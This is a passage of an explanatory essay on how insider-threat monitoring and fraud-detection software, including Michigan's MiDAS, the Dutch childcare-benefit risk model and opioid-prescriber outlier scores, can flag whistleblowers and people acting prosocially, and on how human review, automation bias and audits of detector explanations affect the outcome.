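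Some agencies adopted safeguards. Grassley's letter praised the intelligence community's inspector general, whose office was developing training that covered both whistleblowing and insider threats. Dan Meyer, who ran that office's whistleblower programme, said employees could approach him anonymously through third parties. The FBI's spokesman cited its whistleblower training and its whistleblower protection office.

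Grassley warned in his speech that agencies would probably see whistleblowers' messages to Congress and inspectors general, but neither side in the dispute described an employee whom the monitoring had exposed.

### Monitoring that reached whistleblowers

In March 2014 the intelligence community's inspector general notified Congress that the CIA, during routine counterintelligence monitoring of government computers, had collected confidential emails between congressional staff and the official in charge of whistleblower protection. Most of the emails concerned whistleblower complaints. The notification remained classified until 2018, when Senator Grassley released it. It does not show that anyone was harmed as a result of the monitoring.

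In an earlier case, in 2010, the Food and Drug Administration deliberately targeted several scientists who had objected to how it reviewed medical devices. It put monitoring software on their computers to find out who was giving confidential business information to the press. The software took regular screenshots and captured messages to congressional staff and lawyers.

As far as is publicly known, neither case began with an anomaly score. The CIA collected the emails in a general sweep, and FDA officials had chosen whom to watch before they installed the software. Both cases are evidence about monitoring, but they support only a narrower point about anomaly detection, that the data a detector needs can include a lawful disclosure.

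### The Commerce Department's security unit

The Investigations and Threat Management Service (ITMS) was a small security unit in the US Department of Commerce. From 2014 it both ran the department's insider-threat hub and investigated the threats the hub found. In 2021 two reports criticised the unit, one from the department itself and one from the Republican minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

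The Senate staff conducted more than 100 interviews and heard from over two dozen whistleblowers. According to their report, ITMS searched the department's servers and monitored employees' email accounts from as early as 2014, and increasingly looked for links to the Chinese government. It searched email for Chinese phrases including those for "funding support", "government support" and "highly secret". The first two would appear in almost any scientist's emails about a grant. One whistleblower said that ITMS opened a case on a researcher even if a Chinese university had only emailed them an invitation to apply to a recruitment programme.

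This was keyword matching with no learned baseline, and people made the most damaging choices. Whistleblowers alleged that the unit targeted divisions with many Asian-American employees and told agents to run "ethnic surnames" through secure databases without any evidence of a threat. A former agent wrote that the unit's leaders refused to let agents close such investigations when they were inconclusive. The staff also found that ITMS investigated its own current and former employees for questioning whether its methods were legal.

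Sherry Chen, a Chinese-born government hydrologist, became the best-known subject of an ITMS investigation. According to Axios' *Commerce unit went "rogue" with race-based investigations, Senate report says*, the unit investigated allegations that she had downloaded unclassified information and given it to a foreign national. Chen said in a lawsuit that agents questioned her for seven hours, denied her a lawyer, ignored evidence in her favour and made her write an incriminating statement. The agents referred the case to the FBI, which arrested her, but prosecutors later dropped all charges.

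Software seems to have played little part in starting that case. The New York Times reported in 2015 that a former classmate in China had asked Chen how the government paid for reservoir repairs. While looking for an answer, she consulted an official at another agency, who then reported her to the Commerce Department. Chen had also used a colleague's password to look at a database of dams, which an access log could have recorded. But her attempt to answer the classmate's question became a possible espionage case because her contact with someone in China raised suspicion.

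The department's own review was less critical of the unit's agents and judged many of its administrative investigations appropriate, but the figures it reported were still poor. When the review began, ITMS had 13 employees and about 1,945 open cases. Only 54 of these had reached full investigation, and perhaps a third of the open cases had seen no activity since 2017 or earlier. The reviewers found only two cases in the unit's history that had led to criminal charges.

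Those numbers don't measure the accuracy of an insider-threat detector, because the caseload was mixed. Most of the open cases were "intakes", the lowest category, and most intakes concerned letters, usually addressed to the Secretary of Commerce. Agents ran the writer's name through databases even when the letter contained no apparent threat. Counting only charges also understates success, since an investigation can stop a leak or clear someone without leading to a charge. But a case left open can itself be a punishment. The Senate staff say that ITMS's inquiries often led to the suspension or loss of security clearances, although later reviews mostly found that its allegations had no merit.

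The Department of Commerce's reviewers recommended that a new hub only analyse information and refer cases elsewhere, as some other agencies' hubs do. They also wanted ITMS's old information reviewed by lawyers and independently corroborated before the department used it in any decision. The department accepted the recommendations and promised to eliminate ITMS within 90 days. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the department would also make clear that it had no authority to conduct counterintelligence.

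### Searching for disloyalty with AI

Someone had to choose the search terms for ITMS, whereas newer software can search for an attitude. In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that political appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to monitor staff and look for language hostile to Musk or President Trump. The agency said it was not using AI in personnel decisions with Musk's team.

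The report relies on what managers said they had heard, and it names nobody whom the software flagged. If it is accurate, the target had shifted from theft to disagreement. An engineer who writes to a colleague that a new policy will let a factory poison a river is criticising her leaders, but she may also be starting to draft a lawful complaint. Software that scores hostility would rank her message above one from someone quietly selling data.

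### The programmes' defence

The people who run these programmes know that the indicators are weak. The FBI's brochure says that most people who show them "will not cross the line and commit a crime". The Marine Corps makes the same point, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that even someone who shows all the indicators may be innocent. Its guide tells employers to ask whether someone who downloads a lot of data needs it for work, and whether someone who comes in at odd hours has a legitimate reason.

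Real insiders have also done grave damage. The FBI's brochure describes Greg Chung, an engineer who stole hundreds of thousands of documents, including secrets about the space shuttle, while spying for China from 1979 to 2006. The Center's guide describes American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company whose software controlled wind turbines. Its largest customer, the Chinese firm Sinovel, enticed an employee in Austria to steal the source code. American Superconductor's value fell from over $1 billion to about $87 million, and its workforce from more than 900 people to about 250. The hundreds who lost their jobs had a stronger interest in catching the thief than any security officer did.

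The case shows how much damage a missed insider can do, but it doesn't show that indicators would have identified this one. A repair crew discovered the theft when it found an unreleased version of the software running on a turbine in China, and the guide doesn't mention any warning signs from the employee.

The claim that indicators only prompt questions also depends on somebody asking them. The simplest way to explain the clerk's 140 files is to ask her. But the FBI's brochure advises employers who believe that an employee is a spy to call in counterintelligence experts and not to alert the person. This makes sense for a real spy, who would destroy the evidence, but it also rules out the conversation that would clear an innocent employee. The analyst can ask the clerk's supervisor, who probably knows about the dates. But the engineer's supervisor approved the suspect contract, so asking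 him would reveal that she had been looking at it.

### Whether protected channels are enough

The law protects whistleblowers who use official channels, but most of that protection applies after an employer has retaliated, and the employee has to know what happened and how to challenge it. FBI employees have their own rules. Congress extended their protection in 2016 to cover reports made to direct supervisors, but GAO found that the Justice Department took seven years to update its regulations. Some staff had difficulties in the meantime. Mandatory training also did not cover the department's inspector general's power to review security clearance decisions that employees believe were retaliatory.

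GAO found only four FBI employees who had alleged such a decision between 2018 and 2023. The low number may mean retaliation through clearances is uncommon. It may also reflect the gap in training, or the difficulty of proving a link between a disclosure and an alert the employee has never seen.

Legal protection also does little to keep a whistleblower anonymous if the employer can see who uses the channel. Suppose the engineer emails the inspector general on Monday, and on Thursday an investigator asks her office of 30 people for the contract files. The message may be confidential, but the employer can identify her from a log showing that only one of the 30 wrote to the inspector general that week.

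An agency could remove messages to inspectors general and Congress from the monitoring data before any analyst sees them. It would have to remove the record that a message was sent as well as the content. This would weaken security only slightly, since spies have no obvious reason to send stolen files to an inspector general. Employees could also avoid the agency's network altogether by accepting Meyer's offer to hear from them through third parties, at least if they make the first contact from home.

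These measures hide the engineer's disclosure, but the hub will still see her prepare for it by searching another team's files and copying the test results. If the hub can no longer see whom she wrote to, it loses the best evidence that she is not a leaker. Someone outside her chain of command therefore has to be able to match the alert with the disclosure without telling her managers. The inspector general is the natural choice, because that office already knows about the complaint.

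That arrangement depends on the inspector general being independent and willing to act. The Commerce Department inspector general's record is mixed. The Senate staff say that the inspector general began receiving complaints about ITMS in 2017 and failed to deal with the unit's lack of legal authority. But the department says that a report the same inspector general delivered in March 2021 prompted the review that led it to close the unit.

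## Fraud detection and unusual but legitimate conduct

When an insider-threat programme flags an employee, her supervisor can usually explain what she was doing, but the official who handles a fraud alert has rarely met the benefit claimant, doctor or charity it concerns.

Institutions also tend to act sooner on a fraud alert than on a security alert, because money is hard to get back once someone has spent it. A security analyst can watch an employee for weeks before doing anything, but a bank or benefit office often holds a payment before investigating, so a person flagged by mistake goes without the money in the meantime.

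### How the systems choose whom to check

Record matching compares one party's report with another's. For example, a benefit office might check the weeks a man claimed unemployment benefit against the wages his employer reported. Peer comparison uses measures like the z-score to find outliers, such as a doctor who prescribes far more strong painkillers than others in her specialty. A risk score estimates how closely a new claim resembles past claims that staff found to be wrong.

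Of these methods, only peer comparison specifically looks for unusual cases. Mismatched records may be very common, and a claim can resemble past errors without being unusual. The two failures described below involved record matching in Michigan and a risk score in the Netherlands, so they are only indirect evidence about anomaly detection. They are better evidence of how institutions treat innocent people after software flags them.

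### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency automated its fraud work after a deep recession, launching a system called MiDAS in October 2013. The agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's science and technology policy programme (STPP, 2024). The state's auditor had also found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. A contractor had recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to find claimants guilty of fraud, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*.

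MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported each quarter with the benefits people had received. If an employer didn't say which weeks the wages were for, the software spread them equally over all 13 weeks of the quarter. Suppose a cook earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven. The software would divide his $7,800 by 13 and record wages of $600 in every week, including the seven in which he earned nothing.

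It would then send the cook a questionnaire asking whether he had intentionally given false information and why he had believed he was entitled to benefits. If he chose "I needed the money", the software would find intentional fraud, even if he had denied giving false information. If he didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, it would find fraud by default. The system reviewed six years of claims, so some questionnaires went to people who no longer received benefits and had little reason to check their accounts. The emails telling them to log in didn't mention fraud.

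The penalty was usually four times the overpayment, plus interest of 1% a month, and the agency could collect it from tax refunds and wages. The agency told one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, to repay $7,095 and charged her a penalty of $28,380 because she had not answered a questionnaire. Cahoo said she did not know about the questionnaire, though someone had checked her online account 22 times in the meantime. The agency later overturned the finding.

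The agency stopped making these automatic decisions in August 2015 and then reviewed the cases in which people had not appealed. The figures come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program only | 40,195 | 85% |
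| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All reviewed cases | 62,784 | 70% |

People often quote a higher error rate of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported from an earlier review of only some of the cases. The extent of automation is also disputed. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* says the state acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions, but the agency's figures show that an investigator was involved in more than a third of cases. The court ruling cites a much lower agency estimate of automation, that about 14.8% of findings might have been automatic. That estimate probably uses a narrower definition of "automatic", since the 40,195 cases with no investigator are 64% of those reviewed.

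Investigators did better than the computer alone, but the agency still reversed 44% of the findings in cases they had handled. Some of the difference may be due to which cases they received. According to the ruling, staff could make fraud findings using the same decision trees as the software, so having a person involved did not guarantee an independent judgement.

The Talent Investment Agency says that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The record matching had therefore often found a real overpayment. MiDAS couldn't assess intent, so inferring it from an overpayment was a mistake. The agency punished people for fraud, although the system was much more accurate at detecting overpayments than at detecting fraud.

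WKAR (2017) reports that Michigan dropped criminal charges against 186 people and was refunding $20.8 million. A separate $20 million settlement received final approval only in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, based on their own estimate of the year's costs. In 2013 it emerged that a criminal group had brought people into the country to register as residents, claim other benefits and then leave. Politicians demanded a tougher approach to fraud. That year the administration began using a risk model for childcare and housing claims.

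*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the model. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims and used several dozen indicators to give each claim a score between 0 and 1. Staff checked the 100 highest-scoring claims by hand but couldn't see which indicators had raised a score, so they would have struggled to tell a parent what looked wrong.

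The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, reports that the average score was 0.05 and that more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. The administration worked to a monthly quota of checks, which depended on how many staff were available. The indicators included income, debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare. A single mother who cleans offices across the city and leaves her children with a childminder near her work could score higher on several of these indicators without doing anything wrong.

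The model also used Dutch citizenship as an indicator. Not being a Dutch citizen raised an applicant's score, but a second nationality did not change a Dutch citizen's score. The indicator lost its predictive value as the model received more correct claims from foreign parents, and the administration removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged the use of the indicator unlawful and discriminatory, and also fined the administration €2.75 million over its handling of data on dual nationality, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

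Parents with household incomes under €20,000, parents without a partner and parents without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare claims. The Ministry attributes this partly to the benefit itself, because low-income families receive the largest allowances, but says it can't rule out bias. Lighthouse Reports investigated a welfare-fraud system in a European city that used similar inputs, scoring people on their mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke.

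Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says that claimants' payments were suspended as soon as they were selected. The Ministry describes a narrower effect, in which new claimants sometimes waited several months for their first payment, while existing claimants kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase. Either delay could hurt a family with little money, but neither explains debts of tens of thousands of euros.

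Those debts came from the rules and how officials applied them. The *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body of legal experts, says the administration took an "all or nothing" approach. A parent who couldn't prove part of her costs had to repay the whole year's allowance, sometimes €30,000, and the demands could go back five years. The highest administrative court upheld this approach until October 2019. Amnesty International found that a missing signature on a childcare contract was enough to trigger full repayment.

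Officials also treated whole groups of parents as suspects. A special anti-fraud team worked from tips about possible organisers of fraud, separately from the model's monthly selection. It assumed that 80% of the recipients it was investigating were "bad" and 20% "good". In one investigation of a childminding agency, the administration unlawfully stopped the allowances of whole groups and eventually found no fraud.

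Between 2012 and 2019 the administration labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, and 94% of these labels later proved unjustified. The 94% isn't the model's false-positive rate, because Amnesty International says that officials applied the label by default to people they considered fraudsters who owed more than €3,000, and a label also counted as unjustified if nobody had properly recorded the reason for it.

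A rough calculation suggests that much of the affair did not involve the model. The model ran for about 80 months, so at 100 childcare claims a month it would have sent staff about 8,000. The actual number varied with staffing, but by June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. By the end of 2025 the government had assessed more than 69,000 applications for compensation, though not every applicant qualified.

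In May 2026 a Dutch state commission urged the government to stop data-driven fraud profiling because it risks discrimination (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026). A halt would remove one source of unfair selection, but an official who receives a tip could still apply an all-or-nothing rule to a parent who forgot to sign a form.

In both countries, institutions treated people who had made mistakes, or done nothing wrong, as fraudsters. Neither affair shows a system singling people out for helping others. For that, we need to look at people who seem deviant because they serve people others turn away.

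### Doctors who accept patients on high opioid doses

Suppose a doctor retires and leaves 30 patients who have taken high doses of opioid painkillers for years. Stopping suddenly is dangerous. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration warned of reports of severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide among dependent patients whose doctors had abruptly stopped their opioids. Another doctor who takes them on and plans to reduce their doses slowly will immediately become one of the heaviest opioid prescribers in the area.

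For the peer-reviewed study *Access to Primary Care Clinics for Patients With Chronic Pain Receiving Opioids* (2019), Lagisetty and colleagues telephoned clinics in Michigan about a new patient who was taking opioids for chronic pain. About 41% of the 194 clinics would not accept the patient.

*Opioids in Medicare Part D* (2017), by the inspector general of the US health department, also provides evidence that having many of these patients attracts scrutiny. It identified 401 prescribers with "questionable" patterns in Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people, because unusually many of their patients received extreme amounts of opioids or seemed to be collecting prescriptions from several doctors. Counting patients this way doesn't show who first prescribed the high doses, so it could flag a doctor who took over patients already on them.

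Nobody seems to have published how many of the flagged doctors had taken on patients whom others refused. Individual doctors and patients have described investigations of such doctors, but a reader usually can't tell from these anecdotes whether the prescribing was safe. The claim that outlier analysis flags doctors for accepting difficult patients therefore rests mainly on reasoning about how detectors work.

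### How other people's refusals raise a score

The argument can be made exact in a simple case. Suppose an area has n doctors with otherwise identical practices. Of these, k doctors each have c patients on high opioid doses, and the rest have none. The mean is ck/n and the standard deviation is (c/n)√(k(n − k)), so each accepting doctor has a z-score of

z = (c − ck/n) / ((c/n)√(k(n − k))) = √((n − k)/k)

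The score is the square root of the number of doctors who refuse divided by the number who accept. If 50 of 100 doctors accept these patients, each of them scores 1. If only 20 accept, each scores 2, and if only 10 accept, each scores 3. The number of patients, c, cancels out, so a doctor's score can rise from 1 to 3 while she keeps the same patients and treats them the same way.

In practice her caseload will probably grow too, because fewer doctors will share the same patients. If the area has 300 patients, 50 doctors would have six each, but ten would have 30 each. That increase could lead a system that counts patients instead of calculating z-scores to flag her. Real practices also differ in many other ways, which would make her stand out less than the formula implies.

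The score of the pharmacist with interpreted appointments would also rise if her colleagues started sending her every patient who needs an interpreter. The effect doesn't require prosocial conduct, though. A doctor who sells prescriptions also gains patients when honest colleagues turn them away, and this raises his score.

### Charities that send money to conflict zones

Banks monitor payments for signs of money laundering and terrorist financing. A relief charity may collect thousands of small donations in a week and then send most of the money to a new partner near a war zone. A criminal group raising money for fighters could produce the same pattern. The relief charity would also be a clear outlier among charities of its size, most of which may work only in their own country.

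The best official evidence of the resulting difficulties comes from GAO's *Humanitarian Assistance* (2018), which examined 18 American-funded projects in Syria, Somalia, Haiti and Kenya. On seven of them, the organisations in charge reported banking problems such as delayed or refused transfers. Across all their work over the previous five years, 15 of the 18 organisations had experienced such problems. Only one said the problems had harmed the project GAO examined, though two more saw a potential for harm.

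These figures don't show how many delays began with an anomaly alert. Banks also stop payments because a name matches a sanctions list, because another bank in the chain objects, or because a small charity isn't worth the cost of the checks. The organisations usually can't find out which reason applied. The evidence that monitoring software flagged a charity because of its relief work seems to be only anecdotal.

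If most banks close the accounts of charities that work in Syria, the few that keep them open will handle an unusual share of transfers to the region. A regulator that compares banks with one another may then ask those few to explain why.

### Real fraud and dangerous prescribing

Outlier analysis and record matching do find wrongdoing. In Michigan, the review upheld about 6,000 of the computer's fraud findings and about 12,600 of those involving an investigator. Together these made up 30% of the total, which is a terrible rate for a system that punished people automatically but a useful one for a system that only flagged cases for investigators.

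Medicare provides a better-tested figure for what fraud detection saves. Its Fraud Prevention System screens claims with fixed rules, outlier models and other methods. The health department reported that the system identified about $211 million in savings in its second year, and the inspector general certified about $54 million of this as money that Medicare had saved or could expect to save. Both figures include savings from methods other than outlier analysis, and the gap between them is a good reason to distrust uncertified claims about what fraud software saves.

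There seems to be no equally reliable figure for dangerous prescribing. But a patient on an extreme dose is at risk no matter who started her on it, so a health service has a reason to contact her doctor even if the doctor is conscientious.

### Adjusting for case mix

The usual repair is to adjust for case mix, meaning the kinds of patients or clients someone serves. The detector divides what it observed by what it would expect from a typical doctor with the same patients:

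adjusted score = observed amount / expected amount

Suppose the new doctor's practice has 1,000 patients. The 30 she inherited take an average of 200 milligrams of opioids a day, in morphine equivalents, and the other 970 average 1 milligram. Her daily total is 6,970 milligrams, about seven times that of a practice the same size with no such patients. But if patients who arrive on similar doses normally receive 180 milligrams a day from their new doctors, her expected total is 6,370, and her adjusted score is about 1.1.

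A doctor who sells prescriptions might also have 30 patients on 200 milligrams and the same total. If those patients were taking no opioids when they first came to him, his expected total would be about 1,000 milligrams and his adjusted score about 7. The adjustment separates the two doctors because it accounts for what their patients were taking before either doctor made a decision.

The adjustment would fail if it relied on information the doctor controls. Both doctors can record a diagnosis of severe chronic pain, so a detector that adjusted for recorded diagnoses could give both a score near 1. Earlier prescriptions, which other doctors wrote and other pharmacies filled, are much harder to fake.

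The expected amount also depends on what doctors who accept these patients prescribe. If only ten doctors accept them, and all ten keep them on dangerous doses, the adjusted score will make those doses look normal. A medical reviewer therefore still has to judge whether the treatment is safe, perhaps by checking whether doses fall after patients arrive.

Banks could similarly compare a relief charity with others that send money to the same country, although a small bank may have no other such customer. The Dutch administration could have compared low-income parents with other parents who received equally large allowances, which would have removed the part of their overrepresentation that came only from the size of the benefit. But an administration trying to prevent large losses also has a reason to check large payments first, and low-income families would still receive most of those. Adjusting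 the score wouldn't spare these families the extra checks, so the administration would also have to keep paying them until the checks were finished.

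## How an alert becomes a punishment, and what the law requires

An alert does little harm until an institution acts on it. It usually passes through triage, in which an analyst decides which alerts to pursue, then an investigation, a decision and sometimes an appeal. At each stage someone could learn that the clerk opened 140 files to correct her colleague's dates, but she could also lose her job without anyone asking her why she opened them.

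### From triage to appeal

Analysts triaging alerts have little time to consider motives. The Oxford system that Erola and colleagues ran at an IT services firm raised about 356 alerts a day, which would take about 30 hours to review at five minutes each. A working system would raise fewer alerts, but even a tenth as many would take three hours. An analyst working at that speed reads the score, the log and perhaps the clerk's calendar. If the calendar mentions the morning's letters, he may close the case. Otherwise he might write a summary such as "bulk access outside own caseload, after hours". The summary is accurate, and everyone who handles the case later will probably read it first.

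An investigator has more time and can open the files. Their edit history is the best evidence in the clerk's favour, because it shows her replacing wrong dates with right ones. But an investigator looking for theft may confirm that she saved copies to a private folder and stop there. If he asks only whether she copied the files, she has to say yes. Not answering can be worse. In Michigan, the MiDAS software treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

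The manager who makes the decision may have seen none of this evidence. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a commentary, quotes a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon said that the company's system tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the system. But a supervisor will use an override only if he knows of a reason to. If a worker left her station to help a new colleague and the log shows only a gap, a supervisor who does nothing is in effect treating her as idle.

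The facts may be hard to recover by the time of an appeal. If the employer has suspended the clerk's login, she can't open the files that would support her story. The colleague whose dates she corrected may not want to discuss the mistake. If the appeal panel checks only whether the employer followed its own procedure, it will find that the log was accurate and that the manager signed the form.

### Automation bias

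Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it and to overlook problems the machine hasn't flagged. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students also had an automated aid, which was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

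Medical studies have found a smaller effect. *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), pooled experiments on software that advises clinicians. Wrong advice increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

A security analyst who might end someone's career may take more care than students in a flight simulation, who have little to lose. A second experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick supports this, since participants made fewer of these errors when told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In many workplaces, though, analysts have to account for the thieves they miss but never hear about the clerks they wrongly report, so accountability could also make them more willing to accept alerts.

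Two studies of public services are more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This result doesn't show that they would notice bad advice.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied real decisions by staff at an American child-welfare hotline. A technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores, and the staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. They also had information from other sources, including what the caller had told them. An analyst who sees only the log that produced the alert has no such independent information.

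The size of the bias strongly affects an innocent person's chance of being cleared. Suppose a reviewer clears 90% of innocent people when she checks their cases properly, but accepts the alert unchecked 60% of the time. She will clear only 36% of innocent people overall. An employer that tested her only on cases she had checked would greatly overestimate how well she catches mistakes.

### When a machine's record counts as proof

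The Post Office Horizon affair in Britain shows how badly review can fail when prosecutors and courts trust the record. Horizon was accounting software, not an anomaly detector, and from 1999 the Post Office used it to record sales and cash in its branches, many of them run by self-employed subpostmasters. Errors in the software could make it look as though money was missing, and the Post Office demanded that subpostmasters make up these apparent shortfalls. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data, and the Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself.

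Many subpostmasters remembered Post Office staff telling them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, which made dishonesty or incompetence look like the obvious explanation. Horizon's faulty records led some who had stolen nothing to sign accounts they knew didn't balance, because they saw no other way to keep the branch open. Prosecutors could then charge them with false accounting.

The law of evidence made the record harder to challenge. Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer was working properly before relying on its output. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that computers worked unless someone produced evidence that they didn't. A subpostmaster would have needed technical records held by the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, to produce that evidence.

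In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021). It found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall shown by Horizon as a real loss and in effect left defendants to prove otherwise. In 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions by statute.

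Unlike the subpostmasters, who could hope that an expert would find a bug, the clerk faces a correct log showing that she opened 140 files. She has to argue about what the record means, and an investigator may take that as an admission that it is true.

### How far explanations of an alert can be trusted

A reviewer might do better if the software explained its alerts. In an audit published in November 2026, Angdembay tested explanations of detectors built from language models. These detectors score each day by how badly the model predicts that day's log. To explain the scores, researchers use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal activity into recurring patterns called features. They then present the features most active on days of misconduct as the explanation. But a feature that is active on those days may not represent "insider behaviour".

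The usual test of such an explanation is to remove its features inside the model and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. But any interference may make them worse, so the audit compared each removal with a control change that was as similar as possible but left the features in place.

"As similar as possible" depends on how the auditor measures similarity. One standard measure counts a change in every neuron equally, while another counts each change relative to the neuron's typical size. The two measures select different controls, so the same features can appear more or less important. Angdembay's main contribution is the tipping radius, r*, which estimates how far the measure has to move before the features' apparent effect disappears:

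r* = 2|θ| / ‖c‖₁

Here θ is the effect of the removal minus the effect of the control, and ‖c‖₁ is the sum of how strongly θ responds to the weight the measure gives each neuron. Moving the measure a distance r in the most damaging direction changes θ by about r‖c‖₁/2. The explanation is fragile if r*, the distance at which that change cancels θ, is small.

Angdembay ran the test 34 times on seven language models. In 33 of the runs, the tipping radius was at most 18% of the distance between the two standard measures. Moving the measure by that amount removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. Random changes of the same size usually left the effect largely intact, so an ordinary robustness check would have missed the problem. Angdembay had fixed the rules in advance for 14 main runs on publicly released models, and the result held in 13 of them. On the detectors trained specifically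 to find insiders, the effect was often too small to measure reliably.

An auditor has to know the outcome to find the most damaging measure, so an honest auditor is unlikely to choose it by accident. But a vendor that wants its explanation to look sound, or a lawyer who wants that explanation to look worthless, could search for a measure that produces the desired result. Angdembay therefore recommends that auditors choose and disclose the measure before they see any results.

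The audit also found problems that don't depend on this measure. The features in an explanation changed depending on which group of workers was used for comparison. In one analysis, the five chosen features were active on only 14 of 73 test days of misconduct, and all 14 belonged to two people. In another, removing the features made the model worse at predicting behaviour, but no more so on days of misconduct than on ordinary days. For one detector, Angdembay could build a control for only 3 of 600 cases, which suggests some workers might get a tested explanation while others get none.

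Most of the detectors in the audit were trained on simulated office records. The audit also didn't study analysts, so it can't show whether weak explanations lead to worse decisions. Even a perfect explanation would show only what the model relied on. The clerk's manager might learn from it that the alert was based on her after-hours copying, which really happened, and he could become more certain that she was a thief.

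### Whether people are kinder to prosocial deviants

A reviewer who learns that an employee broke a rule for a helpful reason may still not excuse it. *Breaking rules for the right reasons?*, a 2012 paper by Dahling and colleagues, developed a general measure of what Morrison called pro-social rule breaking. In one study, 211 employed students reported how often they broke rules to work more efficiently or to help colleagues or customers, and their supervisors rated their performance. Students who reported more of this rule-breaking got slightly lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.17.

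A second sample contained 109 employees, each rated by a supervisor and a coworker. Rule-breaking had a correlation of −0.23 with coworkers' ratings and −0.15 with supervisors' ratings, but the correlation for supervisors was not statistically significant. Rule-breaking to help coworkers had the clearest negative link with coworkers' ratings. Neither group of raters saw the rule-breakers as more helpful than other employees.

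Dahling and colleagues suggest that observers may overlook the situation and blame the person's character, so a waiter who gives away a dessert to calm a customer looks careless. Or they may understand the motive but fear that small breaches will lead to worse ones. The employees may also have overstated their good intentions. In the first sample, those who reported more helpful rule-breaking also reported more ordinary misconduct, such as wasting materials, with a correlation of 0.54. The low ratings may have been a response to that misconduct.

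The correlations are weak, accounting for about 3% and 5% of the variation in ratings, and most participants were young people in service jobs. The raters also judged performance in general rather than a particular breach whose reasons had been explained to them, so we can't infer from the study what a manager would do after hearing the clerk's explanation.

Experiments with money show more directly that people sometimes punish generosity. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same game with groups in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). The four people in each group received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor got back only 0.4. After seeing one another's contributions, players could pay one token to take three away from another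 player.

Players often punished people who had contributed less than they had, and in every city some also punished people who had contributed as much or more. Punishing the latter was rare in cities such as Boston and Melbourne but common in others, including Muscat and Athens. Some groups of participants punished high contributors as much as low ones, and in some groups the punishment of generous players was strong enough to cancel the gain in cooperation that punishment otherwise brought. Such punishment was more common in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms of civic cooperation. Revenge seems to explain part of it, since people punished earlier sometimes retaliated against those they suspected of punishing them.

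*The Desire to Expel Unselfish Members from the Group* (Parks and Stone, 2010) found similar hostility that was not revenge. Students played a game in groups whose other members the researchers had invented. One invented member gave a lot to the group and took little. Many students wanted to expel this member, as they did a selfish one. Follow-up studies ruled out the explanation that the unselfish member merely seemed confused or unpredictable. Some students thought this member set a standard that made them look bad, and others thought the member was breaking the group's rules.

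A pharmacist who gives each patient 35 minutes could provoke both reactions in colleagues who allow 20. These experiments involved small stakes among strangers, and the punishers belonged to the group, whereas an outside investigator has no reason to feel shown up by the pharmacist. The findings therefore give more reason to worry about colleagues' testimony than about the investigator's own judgement. Some of the pharmacists he asks about her may resent the conduct that should clear her.

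### What a reviewer can fix

A human reviewer can find facts that the software never had. She can call the supervisor, read the corrected letters, check whether a patient needed an interpreter, or notice that an alert is about the wrong person. The hotline study suggests that people use such information well when they have it. A reviewer needs time, access to sources other than the log, and the authority to close the case. An employer that can't provide these for every alert could still provide them whenever it considers a punishment, since those cases are far fewer.

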